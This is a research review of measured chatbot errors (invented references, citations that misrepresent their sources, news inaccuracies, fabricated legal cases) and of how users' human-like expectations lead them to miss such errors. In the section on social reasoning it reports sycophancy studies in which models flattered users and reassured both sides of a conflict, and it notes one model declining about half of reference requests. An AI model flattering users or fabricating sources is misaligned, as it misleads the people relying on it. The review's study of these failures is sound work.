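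Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. In 55.4% of replies, the model gave a reference that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across all the models and was 35.3% for the five released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. The test was demanding because 50 of the passages had originally been published with an invented reference. Models will probably do better when a user wants a famous report.

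All ten models in Naser's test invented references more often when the prompt asked for "recent" work than when it asked for "seminal" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Recent papers have had less time to appear in the text that models learn from. Overall rates of invented references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, and newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than Haiku 3.5.

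Newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 and 2026 versions of models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families without internet access. In every comparison, the newer version invented more references per reply, even when the share of its citations that were invented had not risen. The researchers suspect that developers now train models to search and cite routinely, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

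A model with web search invents fewer references if it copies them from pages it has found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten AI products from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% for models that search and answer directly, so a long list of links doesn't show that an answer is reliable. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

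*GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citation rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and turning on online search had no consistent effect. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, who examined links rather than whole bibliographic references. Even with search, a model may write some references from memory. For four of the OpenAI models that Rao and colleagues tested, none of the broken links had ever worked, which suggests that the models made them up rather than copying them from out-of-date search results.

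Wrong details are common even when the paper exists. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues could match to a real paper and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the co-authors were invented. Other references had the right title but an identifier for a different paper, including a cardiovascular reference whose identifier led to an orthodontics study. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got between 46% and 54% of reference entries completely right, though missing details were more common than false ones.

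The hardest citation error to notice is a real source that doesn't support the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence with the citation did not faithfully reflect the page, and the rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most sentences were either fully supported or had no basis in the page.

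Another language model made these comparisons, though it agreed well with human raters on a sample. A sentence that the linked page doesn't support may still be true, since a model can write from what it learned in training and then attach a link. In that case the link isn't evidence for the sentence, however good the source. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8% of its citations, yet 42.3% of its citing sentences failed the comparison. A user who sees a link to a government website and doesn't open it learns little about whether the sentence is right.

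Illingworth reports that in his own use of AI, invented references have almost stopped, but summaries now overstate their sources instead, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. In one part of the study, AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, although Claude models stayed close to the originals. Claude also produced the invented 27%, however, so a model that does well on average can still get a particular summary wrong.

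### Factual answers about the news

The largest audits of factual answers concern current affairs. In the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

That figure, which news reports often quote, is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, not the share that were false. Significant sourcing problems, including claims that the cited source didn't support and answers with no source, affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others.

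The share of answers with significant issues varied widely with the kind of question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing, and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions, so users got confident replies to hard questions as well as easy ones.

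Among the assistants' answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, to 37% in answers from May and June 2025. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in the first audit, assistants had altered or made up around one in eight quotations they attributed to BBC articles. Even the later answers do not describe the chatbots people use now.

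For Full Fact's more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them accurately and never repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A reader may miss these errors because the answer was true last year or is true in another part of the UK.

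Checking a chatbot's answer with a search engine has risks. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, so a user who checks a chatbot's answer against one of these summaries may be relying on a less accurate source.

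### Invented cases in court

Courts have the best public record of invented references that users failed to catch. In the first famous case, Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also produced. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

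Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material, along with some in which the use of AI was only alleged. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

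The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is very large given how many cases courts handle. Some of the decline may disappear as he adds decisions he missed earlier. The count can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and a case enters the database only after someone has caught the error.

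Lawyers may also be making errors that are harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. A free online lookup will expose a case that doesn't exist, but Hicks points out that someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument, and that checking whether a later court has overturned it takes a different tool. Specialised legal research tools reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers.

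### Social reasoning

Models learn from text full of stories, arguments, advice columns and online discussions of other people's relationships. To predict how such text continues, a model has to learn a lot about how people react to events and to each other. Post-training then adjusts the model towards replies that people rate highly. This makes chatbots warm and attentive, but it can also make them too agreeable. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one.

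Researchers often test social reasoning with false-belief tasks, taken from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In a typical task, someone moves an object without a character seeing, and the model has to predict where the character will look for it. Michal Kosinski, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), found that the oldest models solved none of 40 such tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. In 2023, Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to a task could make a model fail. GPT-3.5 correctly said that the label on a bag would mislead a character, but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the character could see what was inside.

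Models did better on later tests of social reasoning. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, by James Strachan, Dalila Albergo and colleagues (2024), compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion about what the speaker knew. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as which response would best calm an upset colleague. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in earlier testing.

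Chatbots also do well when people rate replies without knowing who wrote them. In 2023, John Ayers, Adam Poliak and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum and had health professionals compare doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers with little time. A 2025 study by Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht made a harder comparison, with trained crisis-line workers, and raters still found the AI replies more compassionate.

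In experiments by Matan Rubin, Joanna Li and colleagues (2025), people found AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. A low opinion of AI's emotional ability may therefore partly reflect a wish for another person's attention, which better wording can't provide.

Warm replies can still contain bad advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and other colleagues, measured excessive agreement in 11 models. The researchers gave each model descriptions of moral conflicts, presenting the user first as one party and then, separately, as the other. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. A person who sees only one of these conversations can't tell that the other party would have got the same reassurance.

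Such agreement can affect what people do next. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and other colleagues had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too flattering. Newer models may flatter less than the ones in these studies.

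Chatbots can also miss what a person is implying. Stokel-Walker describes an experiment in which researchers posed as a user who had just lost a job and asked a therapy chatbot called Noni for a list of tall bridges in the area. Noni supplied the list and failed to recognise a possible sign of suicidal intent. Multiple-choice tests rarely reveal such failures, because the questions already indicate that there is an emotion to identify.

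Social errors are harder to define than wrong totals or made-up references because there is often no agreed right answer. The answer keys for tests of emotional intelligence rest on theory and expert judgement, and much of the evidence on flattery relies on the verdicts of strangers on an internet forum. Two sensible friends could disagree about whether to confront a sceptical colleague or win them over privately, and an answer that suits one office might fail in another.

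Social advice is also hard to check. The user usually supplies all the facts, and a one-sided account can lead even a careful adviser to the wrong conclusion. Test questions include everything the model needs, which is one reason a high score may not carry over to real advice. The office worker can find out whether the advice was good only by following it, and even then won't know how the colleague would have reacted to a different approach. If the chatbot endorsed the worker's own plan, the advice will probably sound right to the worker.

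### Common beliefs beside the measurements

The machine heuristic is a poor guide to these results. Models without search often invent references, even though citing sources looks like an objective task. Someone who believes that machines lack feeling will probably check a chatbot's personal advice for coldness or clumsiness, but the better-documented fault is agreeing too readily.

The table compares common beliefs with the measurements. "Out of date" means that a belief fits earlier AI systems better than current ones.

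| Common belief | Measured performance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are good at simple sums | GPT-3 already added two-digit numbers without error in 2020, and current chatbots can run code | Agree |
| AI is bad at arithmetic | Long sums defeated the models of 2020–23; written steps and code removed most of these errors | Out of date for chatbots that run code, partly true of quick replies |
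| AI finds complicated mathematics harder than everyday sums | AI proved new research results in 2026; five chatbots got 37–55% of everyday calculations wrong in late 2025 | Out of date |
| Chatbots are good at general knowledge | Few problems with simple, stable facts; significant accuracy problems in 20% of news answers in mid-2025 | Agree on stable facts, differ on recent events |
| A chatbot looks up its references, so they exist | Without search, 2026 models invented 35.3% in Topaz and colleagues' test; with search, 3–13% of links in Rao and colleagues' test probably never existed | Differ, most of all without search |
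| The main risk with AI references is that they are invented | With search, most links are real, but 30.6% of citations in Seo and colleagues' test misrepresented the source | Out of date for chatbots that search |
| AI summaries are accurate (over a third of UK adults trust them completely, according to the EBU and BBC) | AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' to overgeneralise | Differ |
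| AI is bad at understanding feelings | Models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, and people 56% | Differ on tests, which can't show whether AI feels anything |
| A chatbot is a neutral judge of personal conflicts (a view among some heavy users) | Models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases | Differ |

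## The view that people judge AI as they would judge a person

Some people seem to expect chatbots to find complicated mathematics harder than simple sums, as a person would. Users may miss errors because they assume, as they would of a person, that an AI that can do hard things can also do easy ones. This isn't always true of AI, so the assumption could lead users to look for errors in the wrong places.

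Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. Users who project apply to AI a rule of thumb that works well for pupils, colleagues and job applicants, and they can do so without believing that AI is conscious or thinks as people do.

### What one success or failure reveals

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the rule with an "ability model", which resembles the statistics behind standardised school tests. A person judging someone else's work in a subject assumes that the other person has a certain level of ability and that each task has a certain difficulty. Success is more likely when ability is higher or the task is easier. Almost everyone passes an easy task, so passing one reveals little, but failing one is strong evidence of low ability. Few people pass a hard task, so passing one is strong evidence of high ability, and failing one is weaker evidence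 of low ability.

Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. In this invented example, a strong chatbot gets 98% of easy tasks and 80% of hard tasks right, and a weak one gets 80% and 20% right. If the chatbot succeeds at a hard task, the chance that it is strong rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. The table gives the results for each kind of success and failure.

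| What the user has seen | Chance the chatbot is strong | Expected error rate on easy tasks | Expected error rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Success at an easy task | 55% | 10% | 47% |
| Success at a hard task | 80% | 6% | 32% |
| Failure at a hard task | 20% | 16% | 68% |
| Failure at an easy task | 9% | 18% | 75% |

One hard success roughly halves the error rate the user expects on easy tasks, while an easy success hardly changes it.

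This is a quick and sensible way to learn about a chatbot, provided the user knows which tasks are easy for it. Users have a good idea of how hard a task is for people but can only guess how hard it is for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the guess as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

The weight λ is the degree of projection. A user with λ = 1 judges which tasks are hard for the AI entirely by which tasks people find hard, and a user with λ = 0 correctly sees which tasks are hard for the AI.

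### Predictions about school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people didn't predict how well AI would do. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school, and recruited adults online to attempt them. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT failed about one in five problems at every level of difficulty.

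In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant attempted ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. The researchers paid more for accurate predictions. They never mentioned difficulty, and they did not mention human test-takers to participants who were predicting ChatGPT's answers.

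Participants' predictions of a person's success rate fell by about 6.5 percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong (a slope of -0.65). Their predictions for ChatGPT fell by about 3.2 points (a slope of -0.32), although its actual performance did not fall. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

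The gentler slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily show that people project only partly, because participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. They gave it an average 80% chance of success, compared with 64% for a person. Expectations of a strong solver fall less steeply as problems get harder, because a strong solver should manage most moderately hard problems too. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope for people was -0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a person who is good at mathematics. The machine heuristic and human projection are therefore compatible. The heuristic could raise people's expectations of AI across a whole subject, while projection determines which problems they worry about.

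Participants' reactions to new evidence also followed the ability model. They predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and then revised their prediction. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The fitted slope implies that success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on one that 7% fail. The difference between failures on easy and hard problems was smaller, about five points. In the MIT IDE interview *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux says people overreact "to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

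These results show that people use how hard a task is for humans to predict how AI will do, but they may do this without thinking of AI as a person. Someone could expect ChatGPT to fail harder problems because they take more steps, each of which can go wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux also don't insist that projection is a mistake. Most users know little about how an AI system works, so it could be rational for them to start from how a person would do. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the false predictions that projection causes, but might need much longer to learn anything useful.

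### All-or-nothing delegation

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over. Suppose a manager gives an AI system only the hard tasks and sees it do better than the staff. A manager who projects fully concludes that the AI has more ability and is therefore better at the easy tasks too, and hands those over. If the AI does worse than the staff on the hard tasks, the manager concludes that it has less ability and stops using it altogether.

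Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, for someone who projects fully, using AI for only one of two kinds of task is never stable, even when it would give the best results. A choice is stable if it is best given the person's beliefs, and if those beliefs fit the results of the choice as well as the ability model allows. Using no AI is always stable, because someone who never uses it never sees evidence that could change a low opinion of it. They also show that projection makes people slow to adopt an AI system that is improving, and then leads them to use it for tasks that humans still do better.

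They tested this idea with two sets of school problems. People solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best choice was therefore to give the easier problems to a person and the harder ones to the AI. For 60 rounds, participants assigned a problem to one or the other and saw whether the answer was right. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each type.

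For 59 of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided wording that made it sound human. At the end, 34% of participants with Morgan gave it every problem, compared with 15% with the black box. The best choice was also less common with Morgan (55% against 73%).

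Giving the AI all 20 final problems would produce 13.2 right answers on average, only modestly fewer than the 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 from the best division of the work. Using only people would produce 10.1. Most participants in both groups divided the work correctly, which nobody who projected fully would have done. The theorem therefore describes the extreme case of a tendency that seems to be weaker in most people.

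Dreyfuss and Raux had earlier run the same test with 309 people. In that sample too, fewer participants gave every problem to the black box than to Morgan, but participants were no more likely to make the best choice with the black box. The researchers think many had misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so in the second sample they labelled the two sets as grade school and high school level. The evidence that choices improved therefore comes only from the second, smaller sample.

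Participants also expected less of the black box from the start, which could explain some of the difference, but the difference in full delegation remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. Participants' beliefs about the AI's performance on easy and hard problems were more closely related with Morgan than with the black box, where they were unrelated by the end. This is consistent with the human-like presentation encouraging people to think of the AI as having a single level of ability.

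The experiment doesn't show which part of the presentation mattered, because the researchers changed several features together. A separate experiment, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), varied three features of an AI adviser independently. A human writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, a photo of a person had a smaller and uncertain effect, and a human name had no separate effect. If the same holds for projection, renaming a chatbot would make little difference as long as it still wrote like a person.

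A human-like design doesn't always make people think more highly of an AI system. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to different versions of a chatbot. The warmest and most informal version seemed more human to participants than the plainest one, but not more intelligent or competent, and its effect on trust varied by country. This is compatible with the delegation test, because a human-like style could make people generalise more from one task to another without raising their overall opinion of the AI, although Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not test for that.

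### A parenting chatbot's odd mistakes

Besides projecting difficulty, people could also assume that AI misunderstands questions as a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to a library of prepared, human-vetted answers. The advice is sound, but Dewey sometimes misreads a question and gives the answer to a different one.

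For example, a parent might ask which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat would be useless, but a person could conceivably misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food would be equally useless and much stranger. The researchers chose five pairs of failures like these from real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding more reasonable.

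They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful conversations followed by two failures. About half the parents saw the more reasonable failures, and the rest saw the stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among parents who saw the stranger failures, and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more. When the researchers offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the parents who saw the stranger failures used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group. These were only about six and fifteen people, so the evidence on actual use is much weaker than the evidence on trust.

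This experiment is better evidence that people judge AI by human standards than the mathematics experiment is, because the researchers varied how human the misunderstanding seemed rather than how hard the question was. Still, a parent might reasonably worry that a chatbot that can give very odd answers could also give a dangerous one.

The experiment shows underreliance, since the parents turned away from a chatbot that is usually right. But it also suggests that an error makes users less wary when it looks like one a person might make. In the MIT interview, Raux proposes that developers training AI could consider how much each kind of mistake damages trust. If they reduced only the strange mistakes, users might find the remaining errors harder to recognise.

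### The human generalization function

Dreyfuss and Raux began with a theory of how people generalise and tested its predictions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, instead collected thousands of examples of people generalising and looked for patterns. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people use to predict how an AI will do on one question after seeing it answer another.

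The rule matters because people decide what to use AI for. A standard test gives every AI model the same questions, but users tend to ask the questions they think a model can answer. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance as accuracy on the questions people choose to give the model:

human-deployed performance = sum over all questions of (share of use) × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

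How much people use a model for each kind of task depends on what they believe about it, so the model can improve on every test and still become less accurate in use.

In their example, models A and B can both do arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying model A, the user correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic. After seeing model B solve multivariable problems, the user assumes that it can do all three kinds.

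| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Human-deployed performance | 100% | 67% |

Model B can answer everything model A can and more, but a larger share of the answers the user gets from it are wrong. That share doesn't show that the user also gets 100 more right answers. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and model A is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that. A user who checked model B's single-variable answers could get its extra right answers with fewer wrong ones, but most people would see no reason to check someone's answers to easier problems when that person can solve harder ones.

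To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds and used more of those, so the data overstate how often people generalise.

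People revised their beliefs in fairly predictable ways. The best program for predicting these revisions used BERT, a small language model from 2018. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one pair that hadn't, it correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A program that used only whether the AI had answered the previous question correctly was right 60% of the time.

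For pairs chosen at random, the BERT program predicted an average 46% chance that someone would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colours would hardly affect people's expectations on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would. One participant explained a revised estimate by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". The ability model predicts this pattern, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations of individual examples don't always hold.

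They also tested whether the rule predicts people's answers better than AI's. In a small comparison, participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without being told whether a person or a language model had written them. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had written it. This suggests that the rule works better for people, but it can't show that participants would choose to treat a known AI as a person, because they had to use the same rule for both.

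### When a better model leads users astray

Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations would match the actual answers of eight language models. If a user is 80% confident that a model will answer correctly and it does, the score is 0.8. If the answer is wrong, the score is the user's 20% doubt multiplied by α, a weight for how much wrong answers matter. The researchers then rescaled the total to between 0 and 1.

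Each weight α corresponds to a confidence threshold, α/(1 + α), above which it makes sense to use the model. A user who minds a wrong answer as much as a missed opportunity has α = 1 and uses the model when at least 50% confident. A user with α = 99 needs to be 99% confident. The table gives the scores for four of the models. Higher scores mean that expectations fitted the answers better.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
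|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranked first. A likely reason is that seeing GPT-4 succeed more often makes users more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

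However, the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much users doubt the wrong answers, and the figures imply that users' average confidence in those answers was a little over 60% for both Alpaca and GPT-4. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The results show clearly that GPT-4 loses its advantage when mistakes have serious consequences, but they are weaker evidence that it does more harm than a much less capable model.

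These users were also simulated. Vafa and colleagues used the BERT program to estimate what people would believe after seeing each answer, and nobody in this part of the study decided whether to use a model. In the simulation, everyone generalises in the same way from a single earlier answer. Real users often see many answers, and may become more cautious when a mistake would be serious.

After seeing Llama-2 (70B) correctly answer a question about David Hume's theory of morality, study participants raised their expectations for its answer to a question about everyday right and wrong. The model then failed to identify which of two scenarios was clearly immoral, a stabbing or a parent taking away a child's games. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got an arithmetic problem wrong.

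### Do people still react this way?

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have closely repeated them with models from 2025 or 2026. People's expectations may have changed too. In 2022, Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found that people rated a predictive model as less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled "easy". A more recent experiment found a weaker effect.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The researchers had the tool make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams. They knew that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents, so those who trusted the tool more had reason to bid more.

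The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had registered a prediction before the experiment that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more.

This counts against projection as a strong influence on whether people use AI, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a difference of about five cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect. In the survey, easy errors lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them more than hard errors did. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who follow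 the subject may have learned to expect silly mistakes. If so, projection may become less common as AI becomes more familiar.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may accept an AI system that fails in ways a person wouldn't, as long as they can see clearly where it fails. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but nobody finds this confusing. In the experiment, participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made it easy to see where the errors fell, whereas this is much harder to see with a chatbot.

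Judging AI as one would judge a person would do little harm if AI now had difficulty with the same tasks as people, but recent results are mixed. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models' reasoning errors fall into similar categories to people's. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), however, 23 models did addition perfectly but struggled to count zeros in an image. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of social reasoning, models did badly on some questions that nearly all the human experts agreed on.

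### Skipping the easy parts

Findings by Dreyfuss and Raux, and by Vafa and colleagues, imply that once an AI has done something hard, users will stop checking the parts of its answer that a person would find easy. This is a prediction, since neither team studied checking.

The invented figures for strong and weak chatbots show why users would stop checking the easy parts first. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds any error, while a missed error wastes twelve minutes. At first, the user expects an 11% error rate on easy parts, so a check saves about 1.3 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. After the chatbot gets one hard part right, the expected error rate on easy parts is about 6% and a check saves only 0.7 minutes, so the user skips it. The expected error rate on hard parts also falls, from 50% to 32%, but checking them still saves nearly four minutes.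 If the chatbot actually gets one easy part in five wrong, as ChatGPT 3.5 did with easy mathematics problems, each skipped check saves one minute but wastes 2.4 minutes on average.

The office worker's choices fit this prediction. Most people find it hard to predict how a sceptical colleague will react, and many would make a mistake adding up a year's invoices. They can easily copy a notice period from a contract or list a report they have read. A colleague who gave shrewd advice about office politics would also be unlikely to cite a report that doesn't exist. Someone who judged the chatbot as they would a colleague would therefore check the advice and the totals and trust the summary and the references.

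The prediction probably applies mainly to parts of an answer that seem to need the same skill. Vafa and colleagues found that, for most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. For example, their program predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change people's expectations about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux assume a single level of ability only within a subject such as mathematics. A subtle reading of one contract clause might therefore make the worker less likely to check the notice period without affecting whether they check the totals.

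*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when an AI does well on one request and badly on another that looks almost the same. Users want to know how reliable the AI is on the task in front of them, but they usually see only rough signs of its overall quality, such as an impressive answer. In Gans's model, larger AI systems make fewer errors on average but remain uneven, so the problem would persist as AI improves.

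It is uncertain how far results about delegation apply to checking. Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy best predicted whether they delegated to it. But someone who delegates a task can still check the result, and may check more carefully if they delegated only to save time. Participants in the 60-round test also learned after every round whether the answer was right. Chatbot users usually have to check to find that out, so those who skip the easy parts don't learn that those parts contain errors. They could then go on believing that the easy parts are safe, just as someone who never uses AI can keep a low opinion of it.

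Researchers could test this view directly by showing some users an AI succeeding at a hard task and others the same AI succeeding at an easy one. Both groups would then check the same answer, and the researchers would record which parts they examined. If people judge AI as they would judge a person, those who saw the hard success should examine fewer of the easy parts and miss more of the errors in them.

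## The view that fluent and confident answers mislead

Users may also miss errors because chatbots write fluently and confidently. A chatbot can present an invented report as smoothly as a real one, and state the wrong notice period as firmly as the right one. On this view, users react more to the wording than to their beliefs about which tasks AI does well, so they miss errors where the writing is most convincing.

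A colleague who is guessing will often hesitate, stay vague or admit to being unsure, so wording helps people judge whether to trust each other's explanations. If a chatbot writes a firm, detailed explanation whether or not its answer is right, a reader who relies on the same signs will trust its right and wrong answers almost equally.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

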